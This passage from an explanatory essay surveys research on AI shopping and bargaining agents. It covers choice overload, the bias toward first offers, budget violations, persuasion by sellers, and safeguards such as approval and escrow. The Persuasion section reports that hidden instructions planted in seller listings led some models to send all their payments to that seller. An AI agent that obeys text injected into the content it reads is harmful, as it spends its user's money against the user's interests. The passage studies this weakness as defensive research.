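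In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, researchers varied the number of search results the agent saw and ran each condition five times. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning, so its loss may be smaller at higher reasoning settings.

No opponent planted the extra results in this test, although a seller could try to get the same effect by posting many listings. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses didn't reliably lead to better choices. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the agent's input and make a poor offer more likely to arrive first. The measured loss therefore probably comes from both the difficulty of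 comparing many options and a habit of accepting early offers.

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) isolate the first of these problems with tasks that have one right answer and no sellers. As they raised the number of options from 5 to 160, accuracy fell across all the tasks and model families they tested. Longer prompts don't fully explain this. When they added irrelevant text instead of options, Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better on questions that combine several facts, though it lost up to 8.5 percentage points on medical diagnosis. The models also favoured options near the start of the list, and a correct answer near the end became harder to find as the list grew. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but didn't stop the decline.

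Two other remedies worked better. The model can compare options in small groups and then compare the winners, or it can read the whole list in several orders and combine its answers. With 160 options, each method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 points. Both require extra computation, but the amounts can differ a lot. With groups of ten, the model would make 17 comparisons instead of one but read only 176 options in total, because it would reread only the 16 winners. With five orderings of the full list, it would read 800.

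### Taking the first acceptable offer

All the models that Bansal and colleagues tested chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In some cases, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal in every trial. The more capable models showed little preference for businesses listed first in the search results, so an opponent would gain more by replying quickly than by appearing at the top.

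These rates don't show how much money an agent loses by taking the first acceptable offer, because that offer may be as good as the others. Suppose two honest sellers each charge a random price between $8 and $12. An opponent who always replies first with a price of $12 makes every sale to an agent that takes the first acceptable offer. An agent that waited for the other two offers would pay $9.33 on average. The opponent's construction cost is what it spends to reply faster, and the agent could avoid the loss by reading two more messages.

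An agent that waits for offers can still be misled, because the other side can hide what it would pay. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a negotiation in which the agent is the seller and all the buyers open with bids between $9 and $10.50. An untrained model pursued the highest bidder, whose budget was $25.40, and never contacted another buyer whose budget was $40.11. After training, the model asked each buyer to pay the list price of $34.99 before choosing one, which took a few more messages. The paper presents these as sample conversations, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

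Buying agents may also stop bargaining too early when they have plenty to spend. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five different budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. The average discount shrank as budgets grew, and was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. With a large budget, the agent tended to accept any price it could afford. Part of the gap would appear even if the agent always bargained equally hard, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can only afford the product at a discount.

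### Errors in arithmetic and planning

Bargaining agents sometimes agree to losses that they could have calculated beforehand. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and the buyer knew more about demand than the seller. The models had the formulas for their profits, but the weakest group of models still accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest.

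Better models also found more valuable contracts. Before accounting for delay, the strongest group captured 98.9% of the possible gains, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. But the strongest group took slightly longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75. The average across all models was 2.98 rounds, while theory predicts 1.25 for perfectly rational players. If delay reduces the gains as the experiment assumes, the extra rounds destroy 21% to 34% of the possible gains.

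An agent can also break a limit that takes almost no arithmetic to check. In trials by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget as a buyer 11.8% of the time and sold below cost 7.9% of the time. Better bargainers weren't always more careful. The strongest negotiator overall, o3, exceeded its budget 2.7% of the time and sold below cost 0.5% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget only 0.4% of the time. Because the check is so easy, these are probably failures to follow instructions, which more computation might not fix. Ordinary software could compare the price with the budget before any payment goes through.

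Weak models also kept bargaining after a seller had named its lowest price, sometimes until the 30-round limit. Those negotiations ended without a purchase, so they wasted computation and time.

Planning errors matter more when a seller writes its contract to exploit them. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulate a car rental market in which language models play the renters, their assistants and six sellers. The sellers charge about $70 a day for cars that cost them $80, and make up the difference with two fees in a 20-clause agreement. One fee, of up to $12, pays for an add-on that renters can cancel online before a deadline. Renters without an assistant read some of the terms on 83% of days but cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals. About one in six ended the day without a car because they ran out of free time before finishing a booking.

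These renters mostly failed to act on what they had read. Real customers may not read the terms at all, since field research that Huang and Xiao cite finds that only 0.1% to 1% of shoppers open a licence agreement. Simulated renters who read so much are a poor guide to how often people miss a fee, but they are a reasonable way to test whether an assistant can help someone act on what they have read.

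### Persuasion

A seller can also influence an agent with claims that require no calculation. Bansal and colleagues tested listings with fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors, and hidden instructions to choose the seller. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were vulnerable to several of these, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted ordinary persuasion but was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest instructions.

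The manipulation took a few sentences, and a seller can show them to every agent that visits. Thinking longer may not help an agent judge a fake award if it can't look the award up. The loss then comes from misplaced trust rather than limited computation, though the seller can exploit either with as little effort.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes measuring this loss in money by raising the price of a product with a persuasive label until the extra cost just cancels the label's effect on an agent's choice. Equal prices don't show how strong the effect is, because the agent may choose the labelled product every time. If cancelling the effect takes an extra $8, the label works like a hidden $8 discount. For an opponent, that figure is close to L, the loss per use in the profit formula N × L − C. The study used this method in 113,472 trials with seven models and two product categories.

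Setting the opening price is another easy way to influence an agent. In tests of GPT and Gemini models, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) finds that higher opening prices generally led to higher final prices, and that buyers paid less when they made the first offer. Zhu and colleagues describe a related trick in which the seller only has to ask for the buyer's budget early in the conversation. Many buyers revealed it despite instructions to avoid doing so. Some sellers then asked for more than the list price, and four of the nine models sometimes paid it when they could afford to.

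Competition may limit what sellers can gain from an agent's biases. In the simulated market of *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), sellers could exploit AI buyers only when the platform distorted its rankings, which let lower-quality sellers in good positions win more often. This result comes from one market model and doesn't rule out the direct attacks in Bansal's experiments, which needed no help from the platform.

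### When the other side has a better model

An opponent may use a stronger model than the agent's instead of preparing a trap. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect with DeepSeek-R1 as the stronger model. The table compares each weaker model's results with those when DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, across the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Weaker model | As buyer, paid | As seller, received |
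|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% more | 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% more | 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% more | 6.9% less |

The last column shows revenue, so the percentage loss in profit is larger after subtracting what the seller paid for the goods. Most products in the study are expensive, and even 2% of the price of a car is a lot of money.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested models of unequal ability with real people and belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 and let Claude trade for them, without human approval during the negotiations. Anthropic ran the market four times and later carried out the deals from one run. In two runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

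For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so these gaps were roughly an eighth of it. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku. By these averages, an opponent who switched to the better model would profit if it cost less than about $2.50 more per deal to run. These estimates could overstate the effect on price if Opus was also better at finding good trading partners.

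People didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. A user may therefore be unable to tell from an agent's results that a stronger model is worth paying for. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices or its chance of making a sale.

Neither study separates the possible causes. A weaker model might examine fewer alternatives, settle too soon, miscalculate a price or give in to persuasion, any of which would produce a worse deal. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and accepted $35, whereas Opus asked $60 and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku's lower price could reflect a poor estimate of the ruby's value, a failure to look for other buyers, or both.

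The stronger model does not always take the larger share, either. Liang and Xu found that when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was selling, a buyer using GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the gains and one using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% when it sold to the strongest models from other companies. Instructions mattered more than the choice of model. The levels of patience set in the two sides' instructions, which both sides knew, accounted for 90% of the explained variation in shares. Users can change that setting for free, so a small share of the gains is weak evidence that an agent did too little computation.

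### Limits, approval and deposits

A spending limit works only if something enforces it. Zhu and colleagues gave the models their limits as written instructions, and the models violated them as described above. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, which could block the 19.2% of contracts that lost money for one side. They ran their trials without such a check, so they didn't measure how many good deals it might delay or prevent. A spending limit also doesn't stop an agent from overpaying within its budget, and telling the agent about a generous limit may make it bargain less.

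Human approval can catch mistakes that depend on what the user wants. One agent in Project Deal bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a purchase he would probably have vetoed. Huang and Xiao let an assistant cancel the rental add-on once the renter had approved its plan, and timely cancellations rose from 36% to 97%. The rate was still 93% when the assistant could only give advice and the renter had to cancel. The renters were played by language models, which may approve plans more readily than people do. The study also had no assistant that acted without approval, so it can't show how many bad decisions approval prevented.

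In thirty simulated car-rental markets, an assistant with permission to cancel saved its user $13.70 a day while the sellers kept their terms fixed. The saving fell to $8.70 after the sellers raised the daily rate by about $4.40 and cut the hidden fees. About $3.70 of the remaining saving came from the assistant making sure its user got a car, which the new prices hardly affected. Renters without an assistant paid 40 cents more on average, too little to distinguish from no change.

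Sellers had a stronger response, which was to require renters to cancel by phone. This cut the assistant's success rate from 97% to 13%, but it also disqualified the seller from a transparency badge worth about $2 to an assistant and $6.50 to a renter choosing alone. Only about one seller in 18 used any such obstacle. If more renters had assistants, the badge would be worth less on average and sellers would have more reason to block cancellations.

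Deposits can make deception more expensive for sellers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compares a market that relies on reputation with one where sellers also back their claims with money held in escrow. With deposits, counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run (from about 13% of all sales to 3%). Buyers' total gains rose from 776 to 1,485, and sellers' profits rose from $1,234 to $1,625. Like the penalties for placing traps, deposits deter cheating only if someone can detect the cheating.

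Rules that help buyers can still reduce the total gains from trade. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) tests the same pair of restrictions on two scripted sellers. The first seller took all the buyers' gains but still chose the most valuable bundle of goods. The restrictions raised the buyers' gains by 44.0 and cut the seller's by 68.5, a net loss of 24.5. The second seller forced buyers to take goods that cost more to supply than they were worth to the buyers. Buyers again gained 44.0, but this seller lost only 25.3, for a net gain of 18.7. A study that measured only the buyers' gains would have rated the restrictions equally successful in both markets.
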